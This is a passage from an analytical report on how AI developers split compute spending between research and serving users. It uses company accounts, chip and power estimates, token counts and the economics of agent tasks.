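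Sevilla and colleagues give enough detail to roughly separate staff costs from the rest of OpenAI's R&D spending. OpenAI awarded its employees about $6 billion of stock in 2025. Salaries and benefits averaged around $430,000 per employee, or $1.3 billion for the roughly 3,000 people it employed in the middle of the year. If 60% of both sums belongs to R&D, staff accounted for $4.4 billion of the $19.18 billion, leaving $14.8 billion for compute and everything else. The 60% is a guess, because Sevilla and colleagues assumed that OpenAI divides its staff between R&D and operations in the same proportion as its compute.

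OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, give a lower figure of $10.59 billion for R&D, which Zitron believes most likely paid for training models. OpenAI may also have bought R&D compute from other suppliers, so the total was probably between $10.6 billion and $14.8 billion.

### The cost of free users

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million subscribers, according to TechSpot, so about 94% of weekly users paid nothing. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion for paying users, and infer that free users cost around $4 billion. Their own estimate of the total is $8.8 billion, based on a reported gross margin of 33%, which means that inference cost two thirds of the $13.1 billion in revenue.

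The estimated inference bill of $8.8 billion exceeds the $7.5 billion cost of revenue, so if the estimate is right, OpenAI recorded some of its inference under another heading. Sevilla and colleagues think this was sales and marketing, because free access is OpenAI's main way of advertising its products. They noticed that two press reports disagreed about sales and marketing spending in 2024. One put it at $300 million. The other described $2 billion in the first half of 2025 as nearly double the 2024 total, implying a total of at least $1 billion. They suggested that only the second figure included inference for free users. The audited figure for 2024, $1.11 billion, is consistent with the second report.

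OpenAI's agreement to share revenue with Microsoft supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $2.6 billion in 2025, although neither company has confirmed the rate. Sevilla and colleagues note that normal accounting would count this as a cost of goods sold. Together with the $4.5 billion cost of serving paying users, it comes to $7.1 billion. That is nearly all of OpenAI's cost of revenue, so almost none of the total can be the cost of serving free users.

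Only $527 million of the sales and marketing expense went to Microsoft, which counts against this reading. If that expense includes $4 billion of free use, other suppliers must have received about $3.5 billion of it, even though Microsoft was by far the largest supplier under the other headings. Perhaps OpenAI included most free use in its cost of revenue and recorded Microsoft's share of revenue elsewhere. The cost of revenue plus the $527 million is $8.0 billion, which also roughly matches the report of a little over $8 billion. The published figures don't show which reading is right, but much of the free use is more likely to be in sales and marketing, because it's hard to see what else would have raised that expense fivefold in a year.

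The ratio depends only on total inference spending, whichever accounting heading it falls under. In 2025, OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on serving users and $10.6–14.8 billion on R&D compute, so its annual budget ratio was between 1.2 and 1.7. The central estimates for 2024 put it between 2.1 and 2.8, so spending on serving seems to have grown faster than spending on research. In the audited accounts, R&D also grew more slowly (2.5-fold) than the cost of revenue (2.8-fold) and sales and marketing (5.2-fold).

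Some of this R&D was for models that OpenAI hadn't yet released. Sevilla and colleagues tried to match R&D spending with later inference spending for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from August to December 2025. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference for all its products over those four months and about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the launch, which gives a ratio of R&D to inference of 1.25. They had assumed $15 billion of R&D for the whole year, but the audited total was 28% higher. Raising the four-month R&D estimate by the same percentage gives a ratio of 1.6. Both ratios include researchers' pay and exclude research from before April 2025, although GPT-5 built on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models.

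This comparison also shows how a model's short life limits its running cost. In GPT-5's four months, OpenAI's product revenue exceeded its inference spending by about $2 billion, well short of the $5 billion R&D cost. A longer life would have raised both revenue and running cost, but competitors had caught up. Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

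OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is more than twice what it likely spent in 2025. No published figure divides the $50 billion between research and serving.

### Anthropic's single figure for compute

The only published split between Anthropic's training and inference costs dates from before its accounts were public. Epoch AI based it on a December 2025 article in The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training that year and had a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Epoch AI treated the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference. The ratio of training to inference costs is therefore 1.5, close to OpenAI's for the same year.

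On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, and it added third-quarter results a week later. It reported that compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue rose from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion between the same two periods.

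These figures appear to combine training and inference. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says in its profile *Anthropic* that the expense covers more than serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate a gross margin. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic treating compute as one resource that it needs to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models. Anthropic's software shifts work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD to keep costs down, so a list of the chips it rents would show little about what it uses them for.

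Still, the filing can be used to check the estimate for 2025. Anthropic reported $4.381 billion of compute for the first nine months of that year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue in the last quarter was $2.04 billion, or 0.69 times compute expense. Compute in that quarter therefore cost about $2.96 billion, bringing the year's total to $7.3 billion. Epoch AI's two figures add up to $6.8 billion. If the missing $0.5 billion was all R&D, the ratio rises to 1.7, and if it was all inference, the ratio falls to 1.3.

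The same arithmetic gives quarterly figures. The starting point, from Parekh (2026) in *AI*, is $2.51 spent on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Most of the other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $1.77 |
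| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 2.96 | $1.45 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $0.58 |

Epoch AI extended this record back to 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million on compute. It found that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

### What the total implies

A total for compute can still limit the possible splits. Let c be the compute expense per dollar of revenue, and let m be the share of revenue that remains after paying for the compute that serves users, including free ones. Serving then costs (1 − m) for each dollar of revenue, and R&D compute is whatever is left of c:

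R&D compute ÷ serving compute = c/(1 − m) − 1

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's whole compute bill was $5.6 billion, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue (c = 0.48). Serving can't have cost more than that, so the margin was at least 52%. The 40% margin reported for 2025 can't have lasted, because at that margin serving alone would have cost $6.9 billion. The table shows the ratio for different margins.

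| Margin after serving compute | Ratio in Q2 2026 | Ratio in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 1.40 | 1.91 |

The range narrows if we assume that Anthropic spent at least as much on R&D compute in the second quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025, which it probably did because it is competing to build better models. If the margin was 40% in the earlier quarter, Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion on R&D compute in that quarter. Serving would therefore have cost at most $3.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, making the margin at least 67% and the ratio at least 0.45.

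The ratio could have stayed at 1.5 only if serving cost 19 cents per dollar of revenue in that quarter, down from 60 cents in 2025. Running costs for a fixed result do fall quickly, as described in the previous section, and Anthropic may have passed on only part of the savings to its customers. But a threefold drop in about half a year would still be large. The ratio more likely fell as revenue grew rapidly, and it may have gone below 1, which would mean Anthropic spent more on serving than on R&D.

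The third quarter is harder to interpret because Anthropic paid a higher price for part of its computing. Its compute expense rose 77% from the previous quarter, while revenue rose 47%. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) attribute the quarter's operating loss mainly to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations and to $5 billion of short-term compute, which was priced well above Anthropic's long-term contracts. The amount of computing therefore grew less than the expense. Anthropic might have bought this capacity for a training run, which would raise the ratio of training to running costs, or for a rush of customers, which would lower it.

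### The dispute over disclosure

Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, argue that the Securities and Exchange Commission should make Anthropic publish more before it sells shares. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in it and sell it compute. Anthropic publishes neither its payments to each cloud company nor its sales through each marketplace. It also doesn't report how many tokens it processes for customers, what a token costs to produce, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use.

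Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with the oil and gas industry, where producers must report their output, average price and average production cost under common definitions. AI developers would need a common definition of a token before investors could compare them in the same way. Strauss and O'Reilly are concerned with investors' returns, but the same figures would largely show how costs divide between training and inference. Multiplying the tokens processed for customers by the cost per token would give the cost of serving them, and subtracting that from the total would leave the cost of R&D, internal use and idle capacity.

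Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep such figures private. According to Forlini, Anthropic has warned that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could learn about its computing needs through their business with it and use that knowledge in their own strategies. Published token costs would help every competitor in the same way. However, MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed enough in their listing documents for Epoch AI to separate R&D compute from inference, so a developer can evidently disclose this much and still go public.

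A narrower complaint was that Anthropic had left its third quarter out of the October filing to hide weak results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that the company could hardly have prepared full statements to the required standard within 26 days of the quarter's end, and predicted that they would appear in the next amendment, which they did on 2 November. This resolved the complaint about timing but not the one about tokens and suppliers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, was still a preliminary prospectus that the company could change.

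Even the single figure for compute will become harder to interpret. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat these leases more like an investment, such as an oil company's new well, and spread the cost over time. A future change in compute per dollar of revenue could come from this accounting rather than from how Anthropic uses its chips.

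### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI found from their listing documents that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, a ratio of 3.7. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of the year, a ratio of about 20.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute, or about $32 million, in the year to September 2025, and 12.3% of Z.ai's, or about $27 million, in the year to June.

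MiniMax spent somewhat more on serving users than on final training runs. Z.ai probably spent less on serving, since its final runs cost $27 million over a year and serving cost $9 million in the second half of that year. So not every developer resembles OpenAI, which spent several times as much on serving as on final runs in 2024. A ratio that high requires many users. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in six months, and other companies can run its open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3.

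The 22.6% for MiniMax is uncertain mainly because of one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu put between $5 million and $51 million. Without the video models, their estimate is 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. They regard the 12.2% as a lower bound because they removed the video models' final runs but couldn't remove the experiments that led up to them. Z.ai's R&D figure includes only what the company paid outside suppliers. If Z.ai also did research on its own hardware, the true share for final runs would be lower, unless the final runs used that hardware too.

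Epoch AI's two analyses put MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $142 million for nine months and $141 million for a twelve-month period that includes those nine months, so at least one of the figures must be slightly wrong or use a different definition. If the true amount for the nine months was closer to $110 million, the ratio would be 2.9 instead of 3.7.

The shares for all three companies are in dollars. Final runs would account for a larger share of the computing operations (FLOP), because experiments use chips less efficiently. For example, if OpenAI's final runs had 25% utilisation and its other R&D had 10%, the 9.6% of the money spent on final runs would have paid for 21% of the FLOP.

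### The four companies compared

The table lists the ratios and the type of evidence for each. "Audited" figures come from audited accounts, "reported" figures come from a company document or the press, and "estimated" figures are outsiders' calculations. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company, period and measure | R&D | Serving users | Ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024, compute | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | Estimated from press reports |
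| OpenAI 2024, R&D and cost of revenue | 7.81 | 2.65 | 2.9 | Audited, includes pay |
| OpenAI 2025, R&D and cost of revenue | 19.18 | 7.50 | 2.6 | Audited, includes pay |
| OpenAI 2025, payments to Microsoft | 10.59 | 6.05 | 1.8 | Audited, may include shared revenue |
| OpenAI 2025, compute | 10.6–14.8 | 8.8 | 1.2–1.7 | Estimated |
| Anthropic 2025, compute | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | R&D reported, serving estimated |
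| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | 18.8 in total | Not separated | Unknown | Reported, unaudited |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.142 | 0.038 | 3.7 | Reported |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 20 | Reported |

Much of the difference between the companies comes from how many customers they have relative to their research budgets. For each dollar of R&D compute in 2025, Z.ai earned 15 cents of revenue, MiniMax 37 cents, Anthropic $1.10 and OpenAI roughly a dollar. The ratio is highest at Z.ai, second highest at MiniMax, and much lower at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is partly arithmetic, because a company with more revenue has more users to serve. A high ratio may therefore reflect a lack of customers rather than a view about how much training a model should have.

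Every estimate of compute shows more going to R&D than to running models, though all except Z.ai's are well within a factor of ten of the equal split that theory predicts. Growth is a likely reason for the tilt toward R&D, since all four companies were spending more than their sales brought in, partly on research for larger future models, and investors covered the difference. Anthropic's results for 2026 are the first sign of what happens when sales catch up. Its third-quarter revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute bill was less than 5 times as high.

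### Costs outside the accounts

A developer's accounts include only the running costs it pays itself, so OpenAI's leave out what Microsoft spent in 2024 to run OpenAI's models in products such as Copilot and on its Azure cloud. Epoch AI thinks these costs were significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own inference costs, because Microsoft's versions reportedly brought in less revenue. If Microsoft's costs had been just as large, serving OpenAI's models would have cost $3.6 billion in total, and the ratio for the models would have been 1.4, half of OpenAI's own.

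OpenAI and Anthropic had similar ratios in 2025, but Anthropic pays for its cloud partners' inference, while OpenAI's figures exclude Microsoft's costs. Adding those costs would make inference a larger share of spending on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. The accounts of open-weight developers leave out even more. For example, nobody keeps a complete record of what other companies and individuals spend on running Z.ai's models.

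Company accounts also don't show how many chips sit idle. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that must pay for its aircraft even when seats are empty. Anthropic had $69.8 billion of commitments falling due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Sacra. If customers buy less than Anthropic expects, its total expense will be much the same whether researchers use the spare chips or nobody does.

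The accounts also don't show how much R&D spending goes to running models internally. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Customer prices include a profit margin, so they overstate what this use costs OpenAI, and doubling at that pace can't continue for long. OpenAI probably records this use as R&D. If running models took a tenth of the $14.8 billion upper estimate for R&D compute in 2025, counting that tenth as a running cost would lower OpenAI's ratio from 1.7 to 1.3. If it took a fifth, the ratio would be 1.0.

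## What chips, electricity and token counts show

The accounts of four companies leave out most of the world's AI computing. The industry-wide ratio of training and research to inference covers all of it, but nobody measures that ratio directly. Records of chips and electricity suggest that inference uses somewhat more than half of the total, but this estimate involves a lot of guesswork, and the most widely quoted figures have little evidence behind them.

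### Early measurements at Google and Meta

Machine learning used 10–15% of Google's electricity in 2019, 2020 and 2021. In each year, about three fifths of that went to inference and two fifths to training, according to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. They measured one week each April and included research as well as finished products. The ratio of training to inference therefore stayed at about 0.67 while Google's use of machine learning grew.

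Meta's ratio was lower than Google's. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) reported that Meta devoted 10% of its power capacity for AI to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to inference, so the ratio of experiments and training to inference was 0.43. Part of the gap between the two companies may come from the choice of measure. A company needs enough machines for its busiest hour, and some of them sit idle at night, so inference can take up a larger share of its capacity than of its electricity. For one of Meta's recommendation models, the paper also reported that 31% of the energy went to data handling, 29% to experiments and training, and 40% to inference. Excluding data handling, inference took 58%, almost the same share as at Google.

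Both studies predate ChatGPT. Most of the inference they measured was ranking search results, choosing advertisements and recommending posts, which fairly small models do an enormous number of times a day. They provide good evidence about large companies with established products, but little about a laboratory that spends heavily on its next language model.

### A third, a half, two thirds

The figures most often quoted for recent years come from the consulting firm Deloitte, which estimated that inference used a third of AI compute in 2023 and half in 2025, and predicted that it would use about two thirds in 2026. Business Today (2026) repeated the prediction as news. Dudley (2026), in *From training to inference*, an article for a data-centre operator, used the prediction to argue that most of the world's AI compute is no longer used to build models.

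Deloitte cites one source for all three numbers, *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an opinion article on the World Economic Forum's website. It is by Rodrigo Liang, the chief executive of SambaNova, which Deloitte lists among the makers of chips designed for inference. The article puts training ahead of inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023, without giving a source. It also mentions an "emerging consensus" that the two would be roughly equal in 2025, which was a forecast, since the article came out on 3 January 2025. For 2026 it predicts only that inference will pull ahead by a growing margin, so Deloitte's two-thirds figure must have come from somewhere else.

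Liang's article also contains a large arithmetical error. It converts 55 terawatt-hours a year, its figure for New York City's electricity use, to about 10,000 gigawatt-hours a day, but the correct conversion is about 150. The article refers to "workloads" without defining them, whereas Deloitte refers to compute. Deloitte describes post-training as a mixture of training and inference, but doesn't say how it classifies the attempts that a model writes during reinforcement learning.

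Other forecasts give inference a smaller share than Deloitte's does. In its *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook*, the property firm JLL attributes most AI demand in 2025 to training and says inference could overtake it in 2027. In *The future AI workload*, McKinsey expects inference to grow 35% a year and reach about 88 of 219 gigawatts in 2030, just over 40% of all data-centre demand. McKinsey's figures imply that inference used about 20 gigawatts in 2025, which is 44% of the 44 gigawatts it assigns to AI that year. They also imply that inference would take about 56% of AI demand by 2030, well short of the two thirds that Deloitte expected for 2026.

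The forecasters also differ on AI's share of data-centre use. JLL says AI made up about a quarter of data-centre workloads in 2025, while McKinsey says it accounts for more than half of data-centre power. Deloitte's numbers are a guess based on a weak source and shouldn't count as evidence of a measured shift, although they may turn out to be roughly right.

### Who uses the world's chips

It is better to start by counting the chips and finding out who uses them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, counting each chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to an Nvidia H100. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to start work after a sale, or about 12 million if they take six.

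A company's electricity capacity helps to show how many of the chips it was using. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into chips using the power that each type of server draws and the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. By its figures, a megawatt supports about 690 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200s to match about 1,210 H100s. This gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

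The evidence for the other developers is weaker. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied partly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, and neither publishes the division. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median, million H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
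| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the chips in operation if the delay was three months and 51% if it was six. Epoch AI concludes that the five together probably used less than half.

Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents much of it to outside customers. Outside analysts thought that about half of Meta's chips were running recommendation systems in mid-2025. Smaller developers, companies that host open-weight models, and makers of image, video, robotics and biology models also use chips. Epoch AI names these as likely users of the remaining compute but doesn't estimate how much each uses.

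This gap greatly affects the industry ratio. Epoch AI says OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. The table below applies a range of splits to the five developers, which have 38% of the world's working chips, and to everyone else, who have the other 62%. Each cell gives the share of the world's capacity used for inference.

| Inference share at the five developers | Others use 50% for inference | Others use 70% | Others use 90% |
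|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 59% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| 60% | 54% | 66% | 79% |

The middle column uses the 70% that Meta reported before the chatbot boom, which is probably as good a guess as any for a group that includes many recommendation systems and hosts of finished models. This column puts inference at about 60–65% of the total, a ratio of training to inference of around 0.6. The table is consistent with Deloitte's two thirds, but also with an even split. Changing the assumption about the unknown users, from the left column to the right, adds about 25 percentage points, while changing the one about the famous users, from the top row to the bottom, adds only eight.

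The industry ratio may depend more on the leading developers in future. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling each year, while the world's has roughly tripled. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and both quadruple theirs each year, while the world's total keeps growing at its current rate. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If they still spent half their compute on research by then, the industry would move towards an even split, even if no company changed how it divided its compute.

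### Counting tokens

Another way to estimate how much computing goes to inference is to count tokens. The newsletter Exponential View puts the world's traffic at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second, according to Epoch AI. That is around four times what Google reports for its platforms. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so if the average model had 100 billion active parameters, the world's traffic would need 10²¹ FLOP per second.

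The 16 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3.2 × 10²² operations per second at full speed. If they ran at 10% utilisation while serving users, this traffic would occupy 32% of them. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K2.6, the share would be 10%. At 5% utilisation, the shares would be 63% and 20%.

Epoch AI's more detailed model of Kimi K2.6 implies an even smaller share. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's supply, could generate 6 billion tokens per second in response to 25,000-token prompts. If the 5 billion tokens per second of traffic include input, with 25 input tokens for each output token, models worldwide generate only about 190 million tokens per second. That would take about 3% of the Blackwell chips. The calculation assumes well-filled batches around the clock, which no real service achieves.

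Based on token counts, language models could therefore be using anything from a few per cent to well over half of the world's AI chips. The counts also leave out recommendation systems. If the true share is near the low end, most inference on these chips is not text generation, or much of the capacity goes to research, or many chips are idle, but the records don't show which.

The growth rates of token counts and chip capacity are more informative than their levels. Token counts at Google and worldwide have both been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. If the average model stayed the same size, the share of chips needed to serve users would almost triple every year. Starting from 10%, it would exceed 100% in a little over two years.

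That can't happen, so operators have to adjust. They can switch users to smaller models, which Epoch AI thinks is how the industry has coped so far. They can also ration access or raise prices. Anthropic has cut usage limits at peak hours, and Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. A shortage also raises the cost of training, because researchers need the same chips.

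### Chips that suit agents

Newer chips have eased some of this pressure. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the world's capacity for running agents, which grew 4.6-fold, with its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, which grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore supported 77% more agent work than a year before.

This is because memory, rather than arithmetic, usually limits how fast a model writes. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the index behind the 4.6-fold figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the amount of data they can fetch per second, has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2022, and it puts growth in computing capacity over the same period at about 3.3-fold a year. Bandwidth per unit of computing has therefore risen by about a quarter each year.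 That is too little to account for the whole 77%, so larger memories and faster links between chips have presumably contributed too.

The 4.6-fold growth measures how much agent work the chips could do if they did nothing else, so it does not show that the industry is shifting from training to inference. With better chips, an operator can serve the same users with fewer chips and give the rest to researchers. Reinforcement learning also benefits, because it involves generating so much text. Inference takes a larger share of the chips only if demand grows faster than this capacity, as the token counts suggest it does.

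### A task of fifty steps

Agents account for much of the growth in tokens. A model has no memory between calls, so at each step the program running the agent resends the instructions, every earlier action and every result. A speaker in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* puts agent tasks at 20 to 100 steps.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps. The agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and tools return 1,500. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 108,000 at the last. In general, with n steps, a starting context of S tokens and g tokens added per step,

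tokens read = n × S + g × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The model reads a total of 2.95 million tokens in this task and writes 25,000. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so in long tasks most of the tokens the model reads are ones it has already read.

Operators avoid most of the repeated work by caching. When a model reads a token, it computes intermediate values that it needs again when processing later tokens. If the operator keeps these values, the model can reuse them at the next step and process only the 2,000 new tokens. In the example, the model processes 108,000 tokens and reuses cached values for the other 2.84 million, or 96% of the total.

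The costs in the table are based on illustrative prices of $5 per million tokens read, $0.50 per million taken from the cache and $25 per million written. They exclude any storage fee.

| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 2.95 million | 10.9 million |
| Tokens written | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost without caching | $15.38 | $55.75 |
| Cost with caching | $2.59 | $7.64 |

Caching cuts the cost of the 50-step task to about a sixth, but the cost still grows quadratically because the customer pays a little for each reread token. Even with caching, doubling the number of steps roughly triples the cost, raising the average step from 5.2 cents to 7.6 cents. Caches also expire, for instance while an agent waits for a slow program to finish. If only 80% of the input came from the cache, as Epoch AI assumes when it converts software engineers' spending into tokens, the 50-step task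 would cost $4.76.

Storing values for reuse saves the operator computation but takes up memory, which is also scarce. By Epoch AI's figures, the stored values for Kimi K2.6 take about 35 kilobytes per token, even though the model's design compresses them. By the end of the example task, a single agent's values fill 3.8 gigabytes, and the chip has to read them for every token it generates. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes operators moving part of this data to ordinary memory and solid-state drives to free space on the AI chips.

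Long contexts sharply reduce how fast chips can generate tokens when nothing is cached. Epoch AI checked its model of inference against 111 test runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. On that basis, the world's Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The model treats each request as a single turn, so it leaves out the computation that caching saves when an agent returns to the same text, and real agents should do better than the lower figure.

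### What agents consume

Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Agents therefore accounted for 84% of the total. The share is probably lower elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers and its records don't include people who chat with ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

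Agents' share of tokens also exaggerates their share of cost, because agents mostly reread text. At the example's prices, the 50-step task with caching costs an average of about $0.87 per million tokens. A typical OpenRouter request, with about 6,000 tokens read and 800 written, costs about $7.35 per million if nothing comes from a cache. If the first rate applied to all of the agents' tokens and the second to all of the people's, agents would have accounted for 84% of the tokens but only 38% of the spending. Some chats use caches and some agents don't, so agents' true share of spending is probably higher than 38%, though clearly still below their share of tokens. Total token counts will keep overstating the growth in computing as long as agents and caching spread together.

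Budgets give a more direct measure. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. The full amount would come to $75,000 per engineer over 250 working days. If the models read 25 tokens for each one they write, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's employees averaged around a million output tokens a day by the same method. If every programmer in the world who uses AI daily used tokens at rates between Meta's and Apple's, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Today's Blackwell chips couldn't supply the upper part of that range with the longest contexts.

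### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, rates models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether the price of an agent's work has grown with it. If a task twice as long costs twice as much, an agent stays as cheap relative to a human worker. If it costs four times as much, agents may become able to do long tasks well before they are worth using for them.

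Ord used METR's data on how performance rises with spending. He found moderate evidence that the cost of having a model do an hour's worth of human work was rising from one leading model to the next, and that some models, at the limit of their ability, cost about as much as a person. One possible cause, shown in the example above, is that each step costs more as the history grows. Failures may also contribute, since an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so each success costs twice as much as a single attempt.

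METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have charged. This is compatible with Ord's less encouraging result because METR's figure covers successful runs at every length, including many short tasks, while Ord looked at the longest tasks each model could manage. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on benchmarks, where the cost of a fixed result falls and the cost of the best result rises.

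Many agent programs avoid this quadratic growth by replacing old history with a summary. If the agent in the example wrote a 5,000-token summary after every 25 steps and continued from that, a 100-step task would cost about $4.60 instead of $7.64. Each further block of 25 steps would cost about the same as the last, so the cost per hour doesn't have to rise with the length of the task. However, the agent may lose details it needs later.

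Later records don't settle Ord's question. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 for an average of 44 minutes on Artificial Analysis' index, or $36 per hour of the agent's running time. Ord wanted the cost per hour of human work, and an agent can do in an hour what takes a person far more or far less time. Answering his question would require the costs of both successful and failed runs, from several generations of models, on tasks with a known completion time for humans. His finding is best treated as a warning about the hardest tasks a model can do, which become cheaper once a newer model can do them easily.

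### Room for hundreds of millions of agents

Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the hardware now on its way could support. Li and Bye start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. AI chips already used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory produced in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Li and Bye convert the projected shipments into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

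The result is 33 million to 171 million agents using today's most capable models. Agents running without a break would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so they would match the hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. This comparison covers only hours, and Li and Bye note that agents work faster than people but with varying quality. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

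These figures are upper limits because they assume that all of the chips run agents. If half of the capacity went to training and research, the range for the most capable models would fall to about 17–86 million. Delays in building data centres would lower it further.

Paying customers might use only a small share of this compute. Li and Bye calculate that using 20% of it to serve paying users would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually. Earning that much would take only 4–8% of the compute at current prices, or 8–15% if prices halved. Research, free users, the developers' own agents and other companies would have to use the rest, or some of it would stand idle.

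## What it has cost to run dangerous capabilities

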